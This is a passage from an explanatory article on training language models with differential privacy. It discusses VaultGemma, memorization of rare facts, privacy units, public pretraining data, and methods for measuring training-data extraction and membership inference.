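The last row is the least reliable. The estimated best size stays at 330 million parameters when the data grow tenfold. That is about the size of one of the BERT models in the experiment, and because the fit interpolates between those models, the estimate may simply reflect the nearest size tested. McKenna and colleagues also suggest that a billion people's data, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations could support a private model with a billion parameters, compared with about 20 billion under an ordinary scaling law. The estimates of 330 million and a billion are not far apart if several sizes perform almost equally well,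 as they report for many settings.

VaultGemma gives the approach some support. Its team refitted the laws with a better treatment of the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), and the finished model's loss was within 1% of the prediction. But VaultGemma has one billion parameters, only slightly more than the biggest BERT model in the original experiments, so the result is weak evidence that the laws would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

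As a rough estimate, a private model with 100 billion parameters, trained at VaultGemma's ratio of tokens to parameters, would need 10,000 times VaultGemma's compute and about 400 passes through the same corpus. Each sequence would be used about 400 times instead of four, so the developer would have to add more noise to keep ε at 2. With more noise, VaultGemma's ratio would no longer be the right one, and nobody has measured the right ratio for a private model of that size.

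There are other reasons not to extend the curves that far. All the BERT runs used a batch of 1,024, and the results for larger batches were calculated by assuming that only the ratio of noise to batch size matters. When this assumption was tested on the smallest model, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same ratio, which the researchers could not fully explain. The experiments also measured only loss on masked words, not what a model can do after the later training that turns it into a chatbot or an agent.

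Differential privacy also makes tuning harder. Developers usually find a good learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one by a known rule, because trying many settings at full size costs too much. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows why the usual rule fails under differential privacy. The useful part of a layer's gradient lies in a few directions and clipping fixes its size, while the noise spreads over every direction and grows with the square root of the layer's width. Making every layer four times as wide therefore halves the ratio of signal to noise in each update, and changing the learning rate doesn't help because it scales both alike. The paper proposes adjusting the noise and clipping in the small model so that each layer has the same ratio of noise to signal as in the large one. This worked on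 small image networks and on GPT-2, all far smaller than frontier models.

No private pretraining run later or larger than VaultGemma's appears to be public. Google claims only that VaultGemma is the largest open-weight model of its kind, so a company could have a larger one that it hasn't released. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, but its example of pretraining is VaultGemma. Amer Sinha of the VaultGemma team still used the same example in a June 2026 talk on private fine-tuning, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

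### Rare facts

Better algorithms and more compute may narrow the gap with ordinary models, but there is a theoretical reason to think some of it will remain. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that the most accurate learning procedure must memorize rare examples, including some that turn out to be useless.

The argument starts from the fact that a few subjects fill much of a corpus, while a very large number appear only once or twice. Each rare subject hardly matters, but together they may make up a good share of what people later ask about. An example that appears once among n examples may come from a subject that makes up about 1/n of all text, in which case the model will probably meet that subject again and should learn it. Or it may be an oddity that will never recur. The learning procedure can't tell which. Memorizing an oddity does little harm to accuracy, but failing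 to memorize an example of a recurring subject loses a correct answer. So the best policy for accuracy is to memorize both, even though the oddities may include the plumber's phone number.

Differential privacy rules this policy out, because the same bound that protects a phone number also prevents the model from learning a minor poet's birthplace from the only page that mentions it. Google acknowledges in its VaultGemma announcement that the model essentially does not learn a fact found in only one sequence.

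How much this matters depends on how much useful knowledge appears in only one sequence. Feldman's argument places no limit on learning facts that appear many times or that a model could work out from others. VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score only partly supports the argument, because the answers to popular trivia questions probably appear on many pages, and the argument doesn't explain why a private model should miss those.

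Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, offer a more direct test. They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked it to write the articles. Another language model then split the results into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the article supported:

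| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics, mostly newer than 2020 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science, articles created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did worse than the ordinary Gemma models on all three sets. Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it had the same mixture of training data, though it has about twice as many parameters. The most surprising result is in the science row, where VaultGemma scored almost the same as GPT-2, even though VaultGemma's corpus probably included those articles and GPT-2 predates them.

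VaultGemma easily beat GPT-2 on AI topics. This may be because its training data covered those topics more often, which would fit Feldman's argument. Thousands of web pages discuss DALL-E, but far fewer discuss follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often each topic appeared in VaultGemma's corpus, so this explanation is a guess.

They did control repetition in a smaller experiment. They invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Each fact appeared between one and 60 times per pass. Without private training, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them.

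This goes well beyond what Feldman's argument predicts. When the privacy unit is one copy, the definition would allow a model to learn a fact with 60 copies, so the failure must come from the noise that DP-SGD adds in that setup. A corpus of 13 billion sequences allows far larger batches, which leave much less noise in the average gradient. The experiment supports the claim that private training raises the number of repetitions a model needs, but it does not establish 60 as the number for VaultGemma or any larger model.

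Ramesh and colleagues found that when a private model has failed to learn a fact, it often gives a false answer instead of leaving the fact out. They connect this to a result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala on calibrated models, which are models whose stated probabilities match how often things are true. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. A calibrated model has to give some probability to what it hasn't seen, so it will produce false statements at roughly that rate or higher.

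A badly calibrated model could do better than this if its errors made it overconfident about facts it had seen. The noise in private training seems to have the opposite effect. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models spread the probability of the next word over more candidates than ordinarily fine-tuned models did, and more so at smaller ε. On unfamiliar material, the noise also changed which candidates ranked highest. They did not train the models to admit uncertainty, which might turn some of the false answers into refusals.

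### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who use differential privacy on language models apply it after ordinary pretraining, when the model already handles language well and has only a limited amount left to learn from the private data. The developer can also train far fewer weights at this stage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the noise affects only those matrices.

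Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, take this further. They first run a short private fine-tuning of the whole model, record how the weights move, and extract the few directions that account for most of the movement. In the second stage, they project each gradient onto those directions, clip the projection, add noise to it, and convert the result back into an update for the full model. Both stages read the private data, so they share one privacy budget. For a fixed ε and δ, the total variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so using fewer dimensions reduces the total noise. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

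Private fine-tuning works less well when the aim is to teach the model new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. The share was 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, slightly below the starting point. On science topics, the private models kept a little over a third of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, even at ε = 16. The noise did not seem to erase what GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning.

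A guarantee on pretraining doesn't cover data that a developer adds in fine-tuning. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer security teams, shows this with VaultGemma. The researchers added canaries, artificial examples whose leakage they could measure, to the fine-tuning data, and VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect the canaries.

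In the same study, memorization fell mostly because the private runs made fewer updates to the weights than the ordinary ones, not because of the added noise. A developer could have had most of that reduction by training for less time, though without a bound that holds against other attacks.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In one common form, the model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training favours the attempts that passed. The problems may be confidential, such as exam questions or customers' support tickets. Zhao and colleagues give what they believe is the first differential privacy guarantee for this kind of training.

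The program combines the gradients from all attempts at a problem and clips the total once, to C, so the number of attempts has no effect on ε. If it clipped each attempt separately, a problem with eight attempts could contribute up to eight times C. Because the program clips once per problem, the guarantee covers each problem together with its reference answer.

They tested the method on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters at ε = 8. To isolate the effect of the rewards, they compared it with an otherwise identical private run in which the rewards had no influence. The rewards improved accuracy by 2.65 percentage points on MATH, which contains competition problems, and by 3.24 on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Part of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in the expected format. The gain was 1.3 points with a scorer that also accepted correct answers in other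 formats. The private model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning on these two tests, but only 45% on a test of common sense, where there was more to gain.

Reducing the privacy budget to ε = 1 lowered the MATH score by at most 1.2 points. This is a much smaller drop than in the experiments on facts, possibly because reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already produce, so it needs less new information from each problem. The gains were small in absolute terms, though, and the model was small. The stated ε also covers only a single run. If a developer tries several settings on the same problems and releases the best model, the total privacy loss is higher than the stated ε.

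When the confidential data are people's preferences between answers, a developer can privately train the reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers. Training another model with those scores is post-processing with respect to the preferences, so their privacy guarantee still holds.

Synthetic data work in a similar way. A developer privately fine-tunes one model on, say, customers' requests, has it write artificial requests, and trains a second model on those by ordinary methods. Because the second model is never trained on the original requests, it inherits the first model's guarantee, and it can be any size and train for any length of time.

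The approach has limits. Zhao and colleagues could not use it for their own task because artificial problems come without verified answers. The first model's errors also carry over to the second. The GPT-J experiment used much the same method as private text generators, and its articles contained more unsupported claims than those from ordinary fine-tuning. And if the first model reproduces a web page from its own pretraining in the artificial text, the second model can learn that page too, because the guarantee covers only the customers' requests.

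## Whose data does the guarantee cover?

A value of ε has no meaning until the developer names the privacy unit. Suppose a patient writes 40 posts about an illness on a web forum, and a developer trains a model on the forum at ε = 2. If the unit is one post, the model may depend very little on any single post and still reveal the illness, because the other 39 mention it too. If the unit is the patient, the same ε limits what all 40 posts together can change. Both guarantees use the same inequality but define "neighbouring datasets" differently.

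The sequence is the most convenient unit for a developer because DP-SGD can clip one gradient per sequence, but sequence boundaries have little to do with what the text means. For *VaultGemma*, Google cut long documents into several 1,024-token sequences and packed short ones together, so one sequence could hold the plumber's page, a recipe and half a court judgment. A guarantee per document would be easier to interpret, but the program would have to limit the combined effect of everything from one document. A guarantee per person requires the developer to know which text belongs to whom. The plumber wants to protect a fact, the phone number, wherever it appears, and a guarantee for that would require finding every passage that reveals it.

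### Seven copies of one page

Google gave better sources more weight in VaultGemma's training mixture, so some documents appeared in it up to seven times. Documents from most sources appeared at most twice. The guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately.

The bound for several copies comes from applying the definition repeatedly. Let P₀ be the probability of some result, such as the model completing the plumber's page, when the corpus contains no copy, and Pₖ the probability when it contains k copies. The definition gives P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₀ + δ and P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ. Together these give P₂ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₀ + (1 + e^ε) × δ. After k steps:

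Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × P₀ + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ

This is the group privacy bound. (Zhao and colleagues derive the same sum, though published versions often replace it with a simpler and larger expression.) With VaultGemma's parameters and seven copies, ε becomes 14. The sum in brackets is about 188,000, which raises δ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows what the bound allows for different numbers of copies, assuming that each copy fits in one sequence:

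| Copies | ε | δ | Highest certainty about membership, starting from 50% | Best chance of guessing nine random digits | Best chance of guessing four random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 88% | 7.5 in a billion | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 98% | 56 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.97% | 3 in a million | 30% |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9999% | 0.12% | no limit |
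| 13 | 26 | above 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With seven copies, the bound leaves membership effectively unprotected, but an attacker could guess a random nine-digit number only about 0.1% of the time. The same factor, e^14 (about 1.2 million), applies to both, but the chance of guessing the number blindly starts at one in a billion. If only four digits are unknown, the bound is useless at five copies. With 13 copies, on the plumber's own page and a dozen directory sites, the bound no longer limits anything.

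A book of 150,000 tokens fills about 147 sequences. Its ε would be 294 and its δ far above 1, so the bound would give the book as a whole no protection. A phone number that appears on only one page would still have the protection of a single sequence. Information that runs through the whole book, such as its plot, would not, and neither would the fact that the book was in the corpus.

These generic bounds hold for any procedure with the stated ε and δ. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates a tighter bound for DP-SGD by tracking how many of the k copies land in the same batch. In a test with 2,000 steps, a sampling probability of 1 in 100 and δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, ε grew almost in proportion to k under this method and exponentially under the generic one. At one noise level, a standard program using the generic method returned an infinite ε for nine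 or more copies.

VaultGemma's training sampled each sequence far less often. The chance that two of seven copies ever shared a batch is below 1%, so for privacy accounting they are much like one sequence sampled seven times as often. A tight calculation would probably put ε well below 14 without raising δ, but the VaultGemma report doesn't include one. Such a calculation would help less for the book, whose sequences would enter batches about 600 times in total.

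### A person as the unit

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) made the user the unit of privacy, comparing training with all of one user's text to training with none of it. The paper rejected the generic group bound because the resulting privacy guarantee would have been too weak.

Developers now have two main ways to get user-level guarantees. They can cap the number of texts per person and run ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to hide that many texts. Or they can sample people instead of texts. The program then averages the gradients from several of each sampled person's texts, clips each person's average, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped averages.

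In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on emails from Enron, a US energy company, treating each sender as a unit. Half the senders had written at most two of the emails in the training set, but one had written 5,049. If the unit were a single email and ε were 1, the generic bound would give a sender with two emails ε = 2 and the busiest sender ε = 5,049. A user-level guarantee gives both the same ε.

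Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each step, so lower is better. Sampling people usually worked slightly better than capping and adding noise. It gave a perplexity of 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1, compared with 18.6 without private training. The gap was much smaller on book summaries, with 27.0 at ε = 8 and 24.1 without private training. These figures combine the loss in quality from private training with the loss from using the larger unit, because they did not run the same comparison with single emails as the unit.

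Google researchers have done this with a somewhat larger model, which has 350 million parameters. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) fine-tuned it on news articles and posts from the programming site StackOverflow. With both methods, the fine-tuned model performed better than the original. A tighter analysis also showed that earlier work on capping had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

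Raising the cap on texts per person keeps more of the data but requires more noise. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of texts per person worked well as a cap when sampling individual texts. For the Enron emails, that would be two per sender, which would keep at most about 15% of the emails. Ganesh and Charles limited their work to fine-tuning partly because training a whole large model privately might take too much compute.

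A larger obstacle for pretraining is that web text rarely has reliable labels showing whose it is. Many pages have no named author, people write under several names, and one page may quote dozens of others. Even the book summaries lacked author names, so Chua and colleagues had to use the book as the unit of privacy. Google's *VaultGemma* announcement acknowledges that user-level privacy would be better where data map clearly to users, and calls the sequence a natural unit for the model's own training mixture.

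### When other people hold the secret

Labelling every text with its author would still not protect everyone whose details appear in it. Suppose Alice emails Bob to say she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the privacy unit is everything a person has sent, that email counts as Alice's data, not Bob's. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) address this by assigning each message to its sender and all its recipients. Their guarantee compares the real dataset with one in which every email that Bob sent or received has different text, so it does not hide who wrote to whom.

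Training then needs a set of messages in which nobody appears more than k times. If each message has one owner, this only requires dropping any messages over a person's limit of k. If messages have several owners, finding the largest such set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Ganesh and colleagues use a simple greedy method, which did about as well as most of the alternatives they tried but favours messages with few recipients. They assume that the list of senders and recipients is available, as it is for email but usually not for a web page.

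If Alice also tells Charlie about the surgery in a message that Bob never receives, this method doesn't count that message as Bob's. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that such cases are normal, because people tell each other things about third parties. In the Enron emails, they found an employee sending a colleague his wife's social security number. She did not work at Enron, so a system that treats each employee as a unit of protection would have no unit for her. Her number would be safe only while it stayed in her husband's messages. If ten colleagues forwarded it, the guarantee would weaken as it does for ten copies of a page.

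Differential privacy gives less protection to facts that more people mention, and Brown and colleagues object that wide sharing doesn't make a fact less private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for about a year before publication. A model trained on their emails could have learned the subject of the investigation from hundreds of people, even with a strict guarantee for each of them.

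Brown and colleagues prefer a standard called contextual integrity, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, under which privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the context in which people shared it. Whether it fits depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Giving the plumber's number to someone with a broken boiler fits the context in which the plumber published it, but giving it to someone who asks how to reach the person living at a certain address may not.

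Brown and colleagues would like a guarantee for each secret, so that removing every mention of Alice's divorce from the corpus would barely change the model. But the developer would have to decide where the secret begins and ends, including whether a question about who has custody of her children counts. Differential privacy was attractive because it avoids such decisions. Today's models are much better at spotting such hints than those of 2022, which weakens the paper's claim that software can't recognise them. They could help a developer group related passages, but the guarantee for that secret wouldn't cover any passage they missed, and the text often doesn't show who was meant to know the secret.

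Defenders of differential privacy can reply that its guarantee never covered what other people say. Brown and colleagues accept that the formal guarantee holds however entangled the text is, and that private training is better for an individual than ordinary training. Their argument is therefore compatible with a certificate that specifies the unit of data it protects, but it shows that a model can protect each user's text without protecting each user's privacy.

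Others have tried to combine contextual integrity with differential privacy. In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Benthall and Cummings (2024) treat contextual integrity as a way to judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, and differential privacy as a way to limit what the flow reveals about individuals. They propose using the context to choose ε. *PIMENTO* (2026) turns written rules about appropriate flows into restricted views of a database, then applies differential privacy to queries on those views. That suits a system that can check each query before answering it, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can query the model without any such check.

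### "Public" pretraining data

A guarantee on fine-tuning doesn't cover the web text from pretraining, because D and D′ are two versions of the fine-tuning data and both runs start from the same pretrained weights. Developers usually leave that text outside the guarantee because they consider it public.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, illustrate this with an imaginary company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². A user named Peter W. types the beginning of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 did memorize his number, which he had included with technical documents in a report to the government. If the company skipped the fine-tuning, it could claim ε = 0 for the chat messages because it never used them, but the model would still give out his number.

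Tramèr and colleagues reject the usual defence that anyone could already read the pages. They argue that people often publish details for one purpose, and sometimes don't publish them at all. GPT-2's training data included a log of a private group chat about politics that the participants probably didn't know was online. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the coding assistant Copilot memorized it, and another user emptied the wallet.

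One objection to this argument is that the original publication caused the harm and the model only repeated the information. Tramèr and colleagues compare the model to someone who collects a person's scattered details and posts them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already public. They call this a moral argument and leave the legal question aside. The argument is strongest for details from obscure pages. If a number already appears on the first page of web search results, a model that repeats it adds little harm.

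Another objection is that developers only need to explain more clearly what the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this would work, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy even without a distinction between two classes of data. They worry that someone whose details leak from a "private" model will also lose trust in properly protected data, such as a census. But a certificate that lists the datasets it covers would at least prevent the false claim, and Peter W. could see that it did not cover his report.

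They also question how much the results with public pretraining prove. Researchers have often tested the method by pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuning privately on CIFAR-10, a smaller one. Every category in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet, so the model has little left to learn from the private data. The paper discusses later tests on medical images, in which models came close to the accuracy of ordinary training. This suggests that public pretraining can help with specialised data too, although those tests did not compare it with private training from scratch.

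Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people explicitly meant for the general public. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have consented, but leave open whether a model trained only on such data would be nearly as useful. Consent is also complicated, because Bob's consent to the use of his messages doesn't cover what they say about Alice.

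### Leaving the data out

The simplest way to get a guarantee for a document is to leave it out of the training data. If no part of the training process uses the document, its existence doesn't change the probability of any resulting model. This gives the document a guarantee of ε = 0 and δ = 0, which holds against every attacker and requires no added noise. For this to hold, the document also can't have influenced the tokenizer or the filters, or been used to train a model that wrote synthetic text for the training data.

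The guarantee covers only the document, though, and other copies may contain the same words. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and gave them the first 25 tokens of each training document. Where a model reproduced the next 25 exactly, they deleted every exact copy of that 50-token passage from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

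Many of those passages had near-copies that differed by a few tokens and so escaped the filter. Others remained in the data as shorter fragments, or followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

The 40% figure probably overstates the problem for personal details. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with an open model of about one billion parameters and found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, unlike most people's phone numbers. The plumber's number is closer to the licences, because directory sites repeat it in different layouts. Deleting the plumber's own page would leave those listings in the corpus, and a filter that looked for the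 page's wording would miss them.

Developers can search for the number itself. Google filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's training data, in addition to using differential privacy. Brown and colleagues accept that filters work for details in a fixed format, but point out that people also spell out digits in words or describe a secret without naming it. Text-matching filters can also miss deliberately disguised material. Liu and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that shared no run of tokens above a chosen length with a target text, and the models still learned to complete it. They did this for six texts, in some cases by training on many short overlapping fragments.

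## How is leakage measured after training?

A developer can test a finished model for leakage whether or not its training was private. In an extraction test, the tester tries to make the model reproduce text from its training data. In membership inference, the tester tries to work out whether a particular text was in that data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to it. Both methods measure the risk by carrying out an attack, as record linkage does for a published table.

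### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

Researchers call the standard test discoverable extraction. The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and has it generate 50 more. The model uses greedy decoding, meaning it always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same continuation. If all 50 generated tokens (about 38 words) match the original, the passage counts as extracted.

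In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters and public training data, and extracted 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

The prompt in this test is unusual. Most studies give the model only the opening of the passage, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) notes, whereas a real conversation contains other text too. An attacker who has the exact words before a phone number may well have the whole page already.

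*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between kinds of prompt. If the model completes the plumber's number from the exact words before it on the page, that is verbatim memorization. The paper calls it associative memorization if a prompt containing only the plumber's name produces the number, and extractable memorization if a generic request for phone numbers does. Most other researchers use "extractable" more broadly, for anything a model can be made to reproduce.

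Some prompts also contain enough information for a model to guess the answer. Given an employee's name and the company's web domain, for example, it can often guess the employee's email address without having seen it.

### From one answer to a probability

Greedy decoding gives a yes or no for each passage, and the "no" can be misleading. Suppose the plumber's number is three tokens long. The model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.9, the correct second token 0.4 after the first, and the correct third token 0.9 after the first two. The probability of the whole number is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324. If a wrong second token has a probability of 0.5, greedy decoding picks it and the test finds no leak. But chatbots usually pick each token at random according to these probabilities, so about one user in three would get the plumber's number.

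Probabilistic extraction measures this product directly. The tester runs the true passage through the model once and records the probability of each token, which takes about as much compute as the greedy test. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001. This threshold is demanding because the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities must be at least about 0.87.

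One example uses a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. The greedy continuation, which takes the most likely token at each step, was a slightly different version of the same sentence, so the standard test would have missed the leak.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, set out how to convert such a probability into a number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the number needed to succeed at least once with probability p is:

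n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

An attacker would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting the *Gatsby* passage, and about 3,000 for a passage that just reaches the 0.001 threshold. Luo and colleagues also tested diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Given the same prompts, these models leaked much less personal information than ordinary ones.

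Repeating a prompt may expose fewer additional passages than one might expect. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the models Comma and DFM each produced ten continuations per prompt. About 2% of continuations reproduced the next 50 tokens of the source, and about 3% of prompts led to at least one such match. Passages that leaked at all did so in about seven of the ten attempts, so the 2% average reflects a small group of passages that leaked most of the time and a large majority that never leaked in ten attempts.

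### Near matches

A model that reproduces a training sentence with one comma changed has still leaked it. Tests for near-verbatim extraction therefore count any continuation within a set edit distance of the original text. Edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to recover the original. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in 50 tokens and add up the probabilities of all qualifying continuations.

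There are too many variants to check them all, because replacing just two tokens already allows more than a trillion. Random sampling would need about 100,000 continuations per passage for a reliable estimate near the 0.001 threshold. The method instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound on the true probability, and computing it takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

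The choice of test changes the extraction rate fourfold, even for the same model and the same Wikipedia passages:

| Test on OLMo 2 32B | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact match | 0.61% |
| Greedy, up to five edits | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001, exact match | 1.42% |
| Probability of at least 0.001, up to five edits | 2.57% |

Edit distance is a better measure of leakage for prose than for personal details. Many of the near matches in *The Great Gatsby* differed only in the spacing around a dash, which hardly matters. A missing space in a phone number is just as harmless, but one wrong digit makes it a different person's number.

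### Memorized or merely predictable?

A model can also reproduce a passage because the passage is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) starts with the extreme case, in which a tester gives a model a training passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model will do so, but it will repeat a new passage just as well, so the result is not evidence of memorization.

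The same problem affects serious methods, including one that searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. Researchers had used it to argue that models memorize a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got the same result with Llama 2 13B, then used the method to make the model produce something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The method therefore can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

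Their remedy is a matched comparison. The tester collects control passages that resemble the candidates in source, format and length but were not in the training data, and scores both groups in exactly the same way. With N controls, the conformal p-value of a candidate is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% would conclude that the model memorized the candidate.

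If the candidate was not in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, however the model works. With 999 controls, p can't fall below 0.1%, so a stricter test needs more controls. The 1% rate applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 passages that were never in the training data should expect about 100 false alarms.

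Cooper and colleagues applied this test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, which were too recent to be included. When the model had to continue for only ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, which is the false-positive rate. Predictability alone would therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions, though the test can't identify which ones.

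With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data. Long exact matches are therefore good evidence of memorization, at least for encyclopedia articles.

The controls are newer than the candidates. Articles about 2024 may be harder for a model to predict because it has no information about that year. If so, 1.84% underestimates how often it would guess older text correctly, and the true share of false positives at ten tokens would be above 24%.

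### A threshold of 10⁻²⁷

To measure leakage of single books, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books known to be in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the later book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then used the highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage as the threshold for the older book.

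These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ is the product of 50 token probabilities and corresponds to an average of about 29% per token. None of the author's new prose was that predictable. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

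These percentages have no false-positive rate because each threshold depends on a single control book. If an author's later book is written in a less predictable style, the threshold will be too low.

A model may memorize text but never output it. If the probability of outputting a passage is 10⁻²¹ per attempt, an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need almost seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of extracting it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if the model has memorized it and would produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, and 18.7% with small edits.

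The rest may still matter for privacy, because an attacker who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need it to print the plumber's number.

### Was this page in the corpus?

In membership inference, the attacker scores a text, for example by how well the model predicts it, and calls it a member of the training data if the score is high enough. Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

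Early results on large language models showed high AUCs, around 0.8, but the benchmarks often took their members from before the model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it. One benchmark used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. Someone could do well on such a benchmark without access to the model, just by looking for recent names and events.

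In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark from the public training data of OLMo 2. They discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token runs with the training data. They then chose members that matched the remaining non-members in wording and length and, where possible, in date and quality. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to tell members from non-members by their words alone, without access to the model, and it did no better than guessing.

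On this benchmark, the two best of 18 attacks tied at an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them is among the simplest. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for memorized text.

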